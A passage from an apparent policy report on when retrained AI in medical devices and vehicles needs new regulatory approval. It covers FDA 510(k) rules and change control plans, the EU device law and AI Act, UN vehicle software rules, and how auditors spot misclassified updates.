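Retraining the nodule software has nothing to do with cybersecurity, and it does more than restore the old specification. The third question is harder. The new network may miss nodules that the old one found, which can delay cancer treatment, but the manufacturer could argue that the radiologist's own reading already controls this risk. The fourth question probably settles the matter. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer enhances an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms, which changes its sensitivity and specificity, and the FDA requires a new 510(k). The nodule software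 would probably need one too, even though it now finds more nodules.

Two surgical robot examples show how fine the distinctions can be. The robot stops if its position sensors disagree by more than a threshold, and the manufacturer wants fewer needless stops. In the first example, the manufacturer lets the instrument tip move further after a fault than the cleared specification allowed. This change requires a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer's analysis found the distance safe. In the second, the software calculates movement more accurately and keeps the tip within the old limit, so the change does not require a submission under the third question. A manufacturer that adjusts a confidence threshold when it retrains a model should likewise check whether the threshold serves as a safeguard.

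The FDA wrote this guidance for software in general, and none of its examples is a retrained neural network. The closest passage may be the one on core algorithms, where the agency warns that a complete rewrite can need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. Retraining can change every parameter, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the algorithm is essentially unchanged. It would have a better case if the new data came from the same hospitals and scanners and performance barely changed.

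The FDA's goal is to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the manufacturer's answers. A manufacturer that retrains every few weeks cannot wait that long for each decision. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative in which the agency reviews a plan for specified changes in advance.

### The same software in the European Union

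For now, the nodule software's approval depends on the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Most such software is examined before sale by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For devices whose technical file has its own certificate, mainly the highest-risk ones, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For other devices, it checks the manufacturer's quality system and a sample of the technical files, and the manufacturer must report any substantial changes planned for that system or its range of devices.

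The EU's AI Act will add a second test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring. Medical devices will have to meet both the Act and device law. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it will relax because device law already gives equal protection.

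Under Article 43(4), whose wording appears in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* reproduces most of the definition from Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- the provider, usually the manufacturer, had not foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment; and
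- it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose.

Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. These changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Recital 128 explains "learning" as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. A locked model does not adapt automatically, even if the manufacturer retrains it every month, so the exemption does not clearly cover it.

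The definition may produce the same result if the provider planned the retraining in its initial assessment, because the first condition then fails whether or not the model is locked. The manufacturer of the nodule software could have described retraining on new scanners, the data it would use and the accuracy each version must reach. A retrain that stays within that description should then not need a new assessment. Stating only that the model "may be retrained periodically" would be a weak basis for skipping a new assessment, since an assessor could not have evaluated changes described so vaguely.

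If the manufacturer did not plan for the retrain, it has to decide whether the retrain affects compliance. The Act requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use. If those instructions give a specificity of 88%, the new version no longer meets the declared figure, and the manufacturer can hardly call compliance unaffected. If both figures had risen, the answer would be less clear. On one reading, compliance is affected only if the device might now fail a requirement. On a stricter reading, new training data always affects compliance, because the Act also regulates the data. The recital's reference to changes that "may affect" compliance supports the stricter reading, but a recital only guides interpretation and cannot override the definition.

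*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) treats routine retraining as a grey area. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In one of the paper's cases, an employer retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. The paper leaves open whether this change is substantial. It notes that providers can choose how broadly to describe future changes in the first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to reassess the system later. At publication, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

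CERRE also describes a case that the definition may miss. A hospital uses one system to estimate surgical risk and another, from a different vendor, to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates. The alarm system sets its thresholds from the first system's risk score. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. A given score now refers to a different group of patients, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of entanglement, and an approver who reviews each product separately has no opportunity to find it.

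Hospitals may also retrain a device on their own patients' data. A hospital that makes a substantial modification can become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to further units until the design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to classify a retrain as minor, because otherwise all the high-risk requirements would apply.

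Separate laws govern machinery and motor vehicles. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation's own definition of substantial modification includes digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan, if they create a hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. Motor vehicles were already in Section B, so Article 43(4) does not apply to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, even though the detector is a safety component under the Act because its purpose is to prevent injury. Its manufacturer has to consult vehicle approval law instead, which the Commission must develop with the Act's requirements in mind.

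### Vehicles under UN and EU rules

Under EU Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer must tell the authority that approved a vehicle type about any change to the particulars recorded in the approval file. The authority can then revise the file, which involves no new tests, or extend the approval, for example if the change calls for further inspections or tests. If the change is too large for an extension, the manufacturer needs a new approval.

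These rules work well for a different brake disc, which the file will describe, but less well for a retrained network, because the file may identify the camera and the braking function without recording anything that retraining alters. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, partly addresses this problem by requiring the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a documented set of processes for preparing, assessing and recording updates. An authority or its technical service audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

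For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the software affects any type-approved system, including the parameters that defined the system or that the authority used to approve it. It must also determine whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether it affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. The manufacturer records the answers, along with the purpose of the update, the tests it ran and whether it sought approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go to the authority before releasing it.

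The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where the X stands for the UN regulation concerned. The number represents all the software relevant to one approval, and inspectors can read it from the car. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extension of the existing approval or to a new approval. Other updates can change the software without changing the number. A separate register lists the software versions that belong to each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files.

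For the low-sun update, the relevant approval is under UN Regulation No. 152, whose pedestrian tests use a dummy that crosses the car's path on a test track. The carmaker reruns the tests with the new detector, and the car passes them all. The carmaker could then record that the update does not affect the approved parameters and release it without contacting the authority. Or it could reason that Regulation No. 152 distinguishes vehicle types partly by features that significantly influence braking performance, and that a better detector is such a feature. It would then notify the authority, which might ask for new tests.

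The second reading is safer for this update because the manufacturer is retraining the network to change when the car brakes. It also matches the position of the UNECE working party that wanted approval for every new version of AI software relevant to type approval. But neither regulation has a special rule for retrained networks, and the few track tests would reveal little about regressions. A detector could pass them while missing more wheelchair users at dusk than before. The manufacturer's duty to consider the safe operation of the vehicle as a whole covers such a case, but only if the manufacturer looks for it.

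Self-driving cars will come under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally No. 185. The vehicle forum voted for the regulation in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The earliest it can be adopted is therefore the end of January 2027, and a country that objects will not be bound. The vehicles it covers include cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

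Regulation No. 185 is a type-approval regulation, so when an approved vehicle type changes, the approval authority decides whether to extend the approval. The safety case behind the approval gives the manufacturer more to compare an update with than a set of track tests would.

### Vehicles in the United States

The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify new vehicles themselves, under the oversight of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They do not certify a car again when they update its software after sale, and they generally need no permission for the low-sun update.

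Other duties still limit what the update may do. A manufacturer may not knowingly make inoperative any equipment that it installed to meet a federal standard. If the new detector causes ghost braking that poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must report a safety defect, which leads to a recall. It must also certify that new cars built with the updated detector meet federal standards. The certification duty currently has little effect on pedestrian braking. When NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, in 2024, it gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

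States can require permits for driverless cars. In California, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy them, and the permit specifies the conditions in which they may drive. An operator that wants to add new areas or conditions has to apply to the department again. These rules don't apply to the running example, because California's statute excludes emergency braking and similar driver aids from its definition of an autonomous vehicle.

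The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in February, would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. As introduced, it would keep self-certification, so a manufacturer would have to maintain its safety case through each update but would not need approval for the update itself. This bill too concerns automated driving, not emergency braking with a driver in charge.

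### Misclassified changes and how an auditor finds them

Manufacturers usually decide first whether an update needs new approval, so an auditor mostly examines decisions not to seek it. Some wrong decisions are deliberate, but manufacturers can also make honest mistakes in applying the rules.

A manufacturer may describe a retrain as a repair. Suppose hospitals that bought the newer scanner report that the nodule software now finds only 86% of nodules. The manufacturer retrains the software, which returns sensitivity to 90%, and records that the change restored the cleared specification. In the FDA's example of such a repair, software cut off patient sample numbers at an invalid character, although the specification had stated how to handle it. The nodule software is different if its cleared specification never covered the new scanner. An auditor can check whether the old version still meets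 that specification by running it on the original test images. If it still finds 90% of nodules there, it does, and the retrain extended the software to a new kind of image.

Another common risk is comparing an update with the wrong version. Engineers naturally test each version against the last one, and the results may go straight into the regulatory file. The auditor should ask for a comparison with the version the authority approved, which is possible only if the manufacturer has kept a working copy of that version and the test data. A manufacturer can also split one change into two so that each looks minor, for example by lowering the confidence threshold in March and retraining in April. Comparing the April version with the approved one shows the combined effect.

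Using the same training process does not guarantee that an updated model will perform as well as the last one, though some manufacturers may argue that it means nothing has really changed. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to recognize false answers, using 36 combinations of model and training-set size, and repeated each combination 59 times, changing only the random seed. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than chance. These models classify text, so the failure rates do not transfer to scans or camera images, but the result does show that approving a training process cannot replace testing the model it produces. An auditor should also ask how many training runs the manufacturer discarded. If it tried ten and released the best, the score on its test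 set may overstate how well the model performs.

A vehicle's software identification number is of limited use for finding updates that should have had new approval. If a manufacturer wrongly decides that an update does not affect the approval, it will leave the number unchanged. The auditor has to compare the files in the car with the register of versions, then read the assessment for each version that differs from the approved one.

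Documents written for other purposes can reveal that an update has been misclassified. A manufacturer may announce in its release notes that the car now recognizes far more pedestrians at dusk, while stating in the regulatory file that the update does not affect braking performance. Large changes to the test scripts are another clue, and the FDA advises manufacturers to find out why the scripts needed changing. In the United States, the usual misclassification is to treat the correction of a possible defect as an ordinary improvement. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped its cars detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in low light. The agency was already investigating collisions with such vehicles.

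Auditors depend on manufacturers' records, and FDA investigators can demand documentation of design changes, including those for which the manufacturer made no submission. The quality rules that require this documentation have since changed, but a note in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for other kinds of change, describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar. Regulation No. 156 gives approval authorities access to the update records. NHTSA can demand information in an investigation, but usually starts one only after complaints or crashes.

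### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in December 2026, except for the AI Act, whose rules for medical devices apply from August 2028.

| Regime | What triggers new approval | Who decides first | Timing | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device with 510(k) clearance | A major change in intended use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer | Clearance before distribution | Seizure, injunction, civil penalties |
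| US device with premarket approval | A change that affects safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer | Usually approval of a supplement before the change | Seizure, injunction, civil penalties, withdrawal of approval |
| EU device under the Medical Device Regulation | For the highest-risk devices, a change that could affect safety or performance; for others, substantial changes to the quality system or device range | Manufacturer | Notified body's approval before the change | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate, national fines |
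| EU device under the AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Provider | New conformity assessment before release | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) |
| Vehicle under UN and EU rules | An effect on a type-approved system or on the approval file | Manufacturer, then the authority once notified | Extension or new approval before release | Withdrawal of approval, EU fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
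| US vehicle with emergency braking | None | Manufacturer | No prior approval; NHTSA can act after release | Recall, civil penalties that can exceed $100 million for related violations |

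## Getting future updates approved in advance under FDA change control plans

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA does most of its review of future updates in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what results each new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without another submission. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

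### Origin and legal basis

The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper on machine-learning software in April 2019. Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the agency began accepting plans before any statute mentioned them. The FDA authorized one early example, Caption Guidance, in February 2020. It helps users take ultrasound images of the heart.

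In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change consistent with an authorized change control plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar that the section applies to every type of device, with or without AI. The agency had published draft guidance for devices in general in August 2024.

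The FDA published its guidance for AI as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small change FDA's final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML*, found that little had changed except the guidance's title, which now refers to AI instead of machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and, according to the consultancy newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 text contained several such references, including definitions of AI and machine learning taken from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

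The procedure itself appears unchanged from the 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk, lawyers who summarized the reissued guidance, describe the same flowchart, number of example scenarios and legal consequences.

### The Description of Modifications

The first part of a PCCP lists the planned changes, with a reason for each. The FDA's guidance recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and gives three kinds that may be suitable:

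- better measured performance, achieved by retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population;
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner, or the patient's age as an additional data field; and
- better performance for a particular group within the original population, once the manufacturer has enough data about that group.

The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device and whether all users will get the same version. A global update installs the same new version on every marketed device. With local updates, versions differ between hospitals or even between patients, and the plan must explain which local conditions justify a difference. Local updates can suit a hospital with unusual patients, but they are harder to test. A manufacturer with 200 hospital customers could end up with 200 versions, and many of those hospitals will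 see too few cases of a disease to test their own version well.

Updates can also be manual or automatic. A person carries out or approves at least one step of a manual update. In an automatic update, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, software changes the model by itself. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but does not generally promise to authorize them. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the software may change and discuss such plans with the agency before submitting them. The guidance clearly covers locked models with manual updates, whereas the EU AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes refers only to systems that continue to learn.

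### The Modification Protocol

The second part explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components, and the FDA recommends including a table that shows which methods apply to which change. The example below is a simplified, hypothetical plan for the lung nodule software from the previous section, which was cleared with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 88%.

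| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Test | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more images from the cleared scanners | Scans from at least five of eight named hospitals | Same network design, after every 20,000 new scans | Sensitivity significantly above 90%, specificity at most 2 points below 88% | One version for all hospitals, with new performance figures |
| Add scanners that meet a minimum resolution | Scans from each new scanner model | Same network design, when a new scanner comes into use | No meaningful loss of sensitivity or specificity on any new scanner | One version for all hospitals, with a new list of scanners |
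| Improve detection in patients with emphysema | Scans of such patients from several hospitals | Same network design, after 2,000 scans of such patients | Higher sensitivity in this group, no meaningful loss in others | One version for all hospitals, with results for this group |

**Data management.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and divide it into separate sets for training the model, choosing between candidate models, and testing the chosen model. Developers must have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the other data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse test data for several updates, it must explain how it will stop developers from gradually learning what is in it. It should also explain how it will replace old data so that the tests reflect current patients and medical practice.

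This component also covers the reference standard, the method for establishing the right answer in each test case. For the nodule software, this might be a CT scan or the majority opinion of three radiologists. If clinicians decide, the plan should state how many there are, what qualifications they have, and how they settle disagreements.

The manufacturer identifies which parts of the software may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a detected shift in the images. It must separately justify changes to the network's design, such as extra layers.

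**Performance evaluation.** The plan sets out the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are the thresholds a version must meet before release. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device and with the most recent update. The second comparison can reveal a sudden drop in performance that earlier gains would otherwise hide. The manufacturer must also test characteristics it did not mean to change and, if the software controls hardware, the effect on the hardware.

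If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong files. This exception is reasonable, but an auditor should read those investigations closely, because a manufacturer that repeats a test often enough may eventually pass by luck.

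**Update procedures.** The last component covers installation, labeling, communication with users and monitoring after release. The labeling should tell users that the device has a PCCP and that updates may change how it performs, but it should not describe changes the manufacturer has not yet made. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer will run the new model on old patient data. A new version of the nodule software could find a nodule on last year's scan that the old version missed, so the manufacturer needs to decide in advance whether anyone will tell the patient.

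### The Impact Assessment

The third part weighs the benefits and risks of the plan. The manufacturer first compares the original device with versions that each include one change. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It must also explain how the tests in the protocol control the identified risks, including the risk that the device becomes less accurate for some groups of patients. The assessment covers the rest of the device as well as the model, which partly addresses the argument for assessing whole systems.

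If the manufacturer can make three changes independently, the device can have 2³ = 8 versions, counting the original. Ten changes allow 1,024, even if each happens only once. Nobody can assess that many combinations individually, which is a reason to keep the list short. In the nodule example, the manufacturer might find that adding scanners makes detection worse in patients with emphysema because few images from the new scanners show such patients. It could then require the emphysema test after every update, including those that only add a scanner.

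### How the FDA reviews a plan

The FDA authorizes a PCCP only as part of a decision on a device. A manufacturer can include one in its first submission or add one to a device already on the market. It can ask for the agency's opinion on a draft beforehand, but that opinion does not authorize the plan. The FDA cites the plan's version number in its authorization letter, so an inspector can later establish which version applies.

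Reviewers may ask for revisions to the plan. If they and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problems, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may still authorize the device without it. Proposing an ambitious plan therefore does not necessarily put the device's authorization at risk, though the manufacturer may lose time.

The manufacturer's quality system matters more than in an ordinary submission, because the manufacturer will make decisions that the FDA would otherwise review. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the manufacturing methods or controls violate the quality rules. For 510(k) devices, it may withhold clearance if the violations are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health.

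### Where a plan stops

The statute bars a PCCP from changing the device's intended use, which is its general purpose. The FDA adds that changes should generally stay within the indications for use, meaning the diseases and patients for which it authorized the device. It considers most changes to the indications too difficult to assess in advance, although a plan might allow some, such as use with an additional accessory.

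In one of the FDA's hypothetical scenarios, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. A retrained version has far fewer false alarms and an estimated sensitivity of 89.5%, and the statistical analysis rules out a true value below 88%. The manufacturer can release it under the plan and update the labeling.

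In the second version of the scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. Doing so requires a new submission, because the plan did not list such a claim and contained no method for testing predictions about the future.

The FDA's example resembles the scenario that Gerke and colleagues discussed, in which staff began to distrust alarms that sounded 15 minutes early. They were concerned with how the device behaves, whereas the FDA's example concerns what the manufacturer wants to claim. The FDA does not discuss a manufacturer that releases the earlier alarms without changing its claims. A plan that measured only sensitivity and false alarms might allow such an update. A manufacturer can address this by including alarm timing among the characteristics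 that must stay the same, and by testing with staff if the timing changes.

A listed change can still fall outside the plan. In another scenario, the device recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for patients with a particular condition and update it only at the hospitals concerned. The manufacturer retrains the model for these patients but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

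A different reference standard can make the same model look much better. Suppose CT scans confirm 100 nodules, and the nodule software finds 90 of them on the X-rays. The manufacturer then replaces CT with a panel of radiologists who look only at the X-rays. They see 85 of the nodules, and the software finds 82 of those. Its measured sensitivity rises from 90% to 96% without any change to the software, because the test no longer includes many of the hardest nodules, which the panel missed.

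The FDA's other four scenarios draw similar lines:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for primary care providers | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Images from a thermographic camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder scans | Significantly higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
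| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and compatibility with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Image processing that is 20% faster and equally accurate | Use in patients outside the intended population, or with a different dose of the drug |

In the shoulder example, the FDA had already authorized the device for children, so the new claim would not have extended its use to more patients. The claim still needed a submission because the plan did not mention it. A manufacturer that expects to make claims about particular groups should therefore list those groups in the plan from the start.

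### Departures from the plan and their legal effect

Before each release, the manufacturer has to check whether the plan lists the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If both are true, it documents and releases the update. If the plan does not list the change, the manufacturer applies the ordinary tests for deciding whether it needs a submission. If the plan lists the change but the staff did not follow the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a submission, because these plans contain only changes that would otherwise require review.

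The FDA treats any failure to follow the plan as a deviation, even if the manufacturer could not follow it. A manufacturer does not deviate if it skips a planned change or files a submission for the change instead of using the plan. Deviations generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can ask a court to seize the devices or stop the manufacturer from selling them. The guidance is not binding, but these penalties come from the statute.

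A plan can therefore be too rigid. If the nodule plan required scans from eight named hospitals and one withdrew, the manufacturer could no longer follow the protocol, however good the new version was. Requiring scans from "at least five of eight named hospitals" avoids this problem and still gives reviewers something definite to assess. If a manufacturer thinks a deviation is insignificant, the FDA strongly encourages it to discuss the deviation with the agency.

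Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. Otherwise, a manufacturer could lower its acceptance criteria after seeing a disappointing result. The FDA intends to focus its review on whatever has changed most, which is the plan if nothing else is new. A shorter procedure, the special 510(k), may be available if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. Any later submission should summarize the updates the manufacturer has already made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review those again, but it needs to know how the current device performs.

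### Comparing later devices with the original version

A 510(k) depends on a comparison with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If the predicate has a PCCP, section 515C requires the comparison to use the version the FDA authorized, without any changes made under the plan.

Suppose the manufacturer of the nodule software uses its plan to raise sensitivity from 90% to 94%, while specificity falls from 88% to 86%. A competitor that wants to use the software as a predicate has to compare its own product with the earlier version, even if no hospital still uses it. The competitor does not have to match the improved sensitivity, but it also cannot cite the lower specificity as an accepted standard, because the FDA has never examined a device with that figure.

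Once the FDA clears the updated version in a later 510(k), that version can become a predicate, and the manufacturer has a new starting point. If the new plan again allowed specificity to fall by two points, the limit would move from 86% to 84%. The FDA could object at that stage, but only if its reviewers looked at the first version as well as the current one.

### How many devices have a plan

The FDA authorized 168 machine-learning devices in 2024, and 28 of them (17%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Nearly all of those manufacturers had only the draft guidance to follow, since the final version came out that December. Manufacturers do not file a submission when they update a device under its plan, so these figures don't show how many updated versions have reached patients.

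GE HealthCare's MIM Contour is a more recent example of a device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026). Calling devices with PCCPs "self-updating" could be misleading, because a plan can also cover versions that engineers retrain, test and release by hand. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose lung fibrosis from CT scans, also has a PCCP.

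The public does not see the plans. The FDA recommends that the public summary of each device describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They may also issue a short statement instead of a 510(k) summary, in which case they should give the information about the plan to anyone who asks. A hospital considering a device should ask for the acceptance criteria, because the manufacturer might write in the summary that updates will "maintain performance" without specifying how much loss the plan permits.

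### Other countries and the IMDRF document

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, known as N90, on 6 August 2026. N90 has no legal force and sets out principles that each country can adapt. IMDRF warns manufacturers that some countries may not accept PCCPs.

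N90 lists five principles. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and managed throughout the product's life. Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had published the same five principles for machine-learning devices in 2023.

The plan in N90 has three parts that closely match the FDA's, but N90 applies to all medical device software, with or without AI. It does not treat retraining as a separate component, and it places data management under performance evaluation. It is more explicit about acceptance criteria, which should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission, whereas IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor changes without reauthorization.

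Japan has had a similar system, IDATEN, since 2020. The authorities confirm a manufacturer's plan for future changes, and the manufacturer then notifies them of each change instead of applying for a new approval. Unlike the FDA's guidance, IDATEN is not limited to AI. The notifications also show the regulator when manufacturers use their plans, a record that the US procedure does not provide for 510(k) devices.

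Health Canada included PCCPs in its guidance on machine-learning devices in February 2025. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has announced plans to introduce them as part of its reform of device law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent procedure, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would let a manufacturer agree on a plan with its notified body. A manufacturer that sells in several of these markets may have to release an update in one country while holding it back in another, and then maintain both versions.

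Vehicle law has nothing quite like a PCCP. The certificate a carmaker needs under UN Regulation No. 156 covers its update process but does not list planned changes or set thresholds for them. A carmaker could write such a plan for its pedestrian detector and offer it to the approval authority as evidence. The plan might list retraining for better detection in rain if the operational design domain already includes rain. Extending the system to dusk would correspond to a new use, which a PCCP could not cover.

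### Vague plans and unforeseen effects

Critics of PCCPs can object that a vague plan, such as one to "improve performance by retraining on new data", would let the manufacturer make almost any update. The FDA answers that reviewers should accept only specific changes, each linked to a test, and that they can refuse a plan without refusing the device. These safeguards work only if reviewers have the time and expertise to challenge what manufacturers propose.

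IMDRF acknowledges that plans make the first review more complex. The FDA's center for medical devices has also lost more than 20% of its staff, according to an August 2025 ProPublica analysis cited by the FDA Group. Each authorized plan should still spare reviewers several later submissions. Whether that outweighs the extra work depends on how often manufacturers use their plans, which the published counts do not show.

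Confidentiality makes it harder to judge whether plans are vague. A manufacturer has a fair claim to keep its training methods secret, since competitors could copy them, but a weaker claim to keep its acceptance criteria secret. A radiologist who knew that a plan allows specificity to fall by two points would know how many more false alarms to expect, and a competitor would gain little from the same information. If the FDA required manufacturers to publish the criteria for every plan, outsiders could compare similar devices and identify criteria that are unusually loose.

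A PCCP requires the manufacturer to predict what kind of change it will make and to commit to a test that the updated model must pass. It does not require a list of the individual cases that a retrained model will newly get wrong, which no manufacturer could provide in advance. Some changes are hard to foresee, and a manufacturer that later wants to make one it did not predict can still use the ordinary route.

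Effects that the plan's tests do not measure, such as the earlier alarms in the monitoring example, are a harder problem. In an ordinary review, FDA staff can examine the finished version and ask questions that nobody had thought of before, but under a PCCP they have to ask all their questions before the new version exists. Only the manufacturer's engineers see the results before release, and they have an interest in the update going ahead. Medical practice can also change, so a test that was sensible when the FDA authorized the plan may no longer reflect how doctors use the device. These risks grow with time, which suggests that a plan should have an expiry date or a limit on the number of updates, though the FDA's guidance does not recommend either.

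### Generative devices built on another company's model

PCCPs fit generative AI less easily. A manufacturer might use another company's large model to build a device that drafts radiology reports. The manufacturer may not know what data the model was trained on, so it cannot provide the description of training that the Modification Protocol requires. It may also be unable to show that its test cases were absent from the training data. If the model's developer replaces the model, the device can change even though its manufacturer did nothing.

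A manufacturer could deal with part of this by contract, for example by securing access to a fixed version of the model for several years. It could then list a switch to a newer model as a planned change and test the device thoroughly each time. But a switch might change the network's design, training data and behavior at once, which is far broader than the limited, specific changes the FDA recommends. Testing is also harder than for the nodule software, which either marks a nodule or does not, because a drafted report can be wrong in many ways, some of them harmless.

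In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). The paper does not set rules but asks for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterward. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest US business lobby, and its members include both device manufacturers and developers of large models. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber wants the FDA to refine this framework and use it to decide how much evidence a device needs. It also warns that rules that are too strict or too lenient could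 delay patients' access to useful products.

The two factors could also help set the limits of a change plan. A manufacturer might reasonably get permission to replace the model in a tool that drafts text for a doctor to check. But if the new model can also order tests without a doctor's approval, the device acts more independently, and the FDA would have good reason to require a new submission even if every accuracy score had improved.

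It is also unclear who would be responsible for the plan. The FDA Group describes a petition from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about models that process both images and text. The company asks whether such a model is a medical device or only a component if its developer sells it for hospitals to train further on their own data. If it is a device, the developer would presumably need authorization and could propose a PCCP that covers hospitals' retraining as local updates. If it is only a component, whoever makes the finished device would have to propose the plan, and that might be a hospital with no experience of FDA submissions. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

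## Setting the test an updated model must pass

A manufacturer's change control plan has to include acceptance criteria, and a carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector needs them too. These criteria have to allow for chance differences in test scores. If the new version only has to score at least as well as the old one on a set of labeled test cases, an equally good version will fail nearly half the time, and a worse one will sometimes pass. The test also has to remain reliable when the manufacturer repeats it for every update over several years.

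### Superiority and non-inferiority

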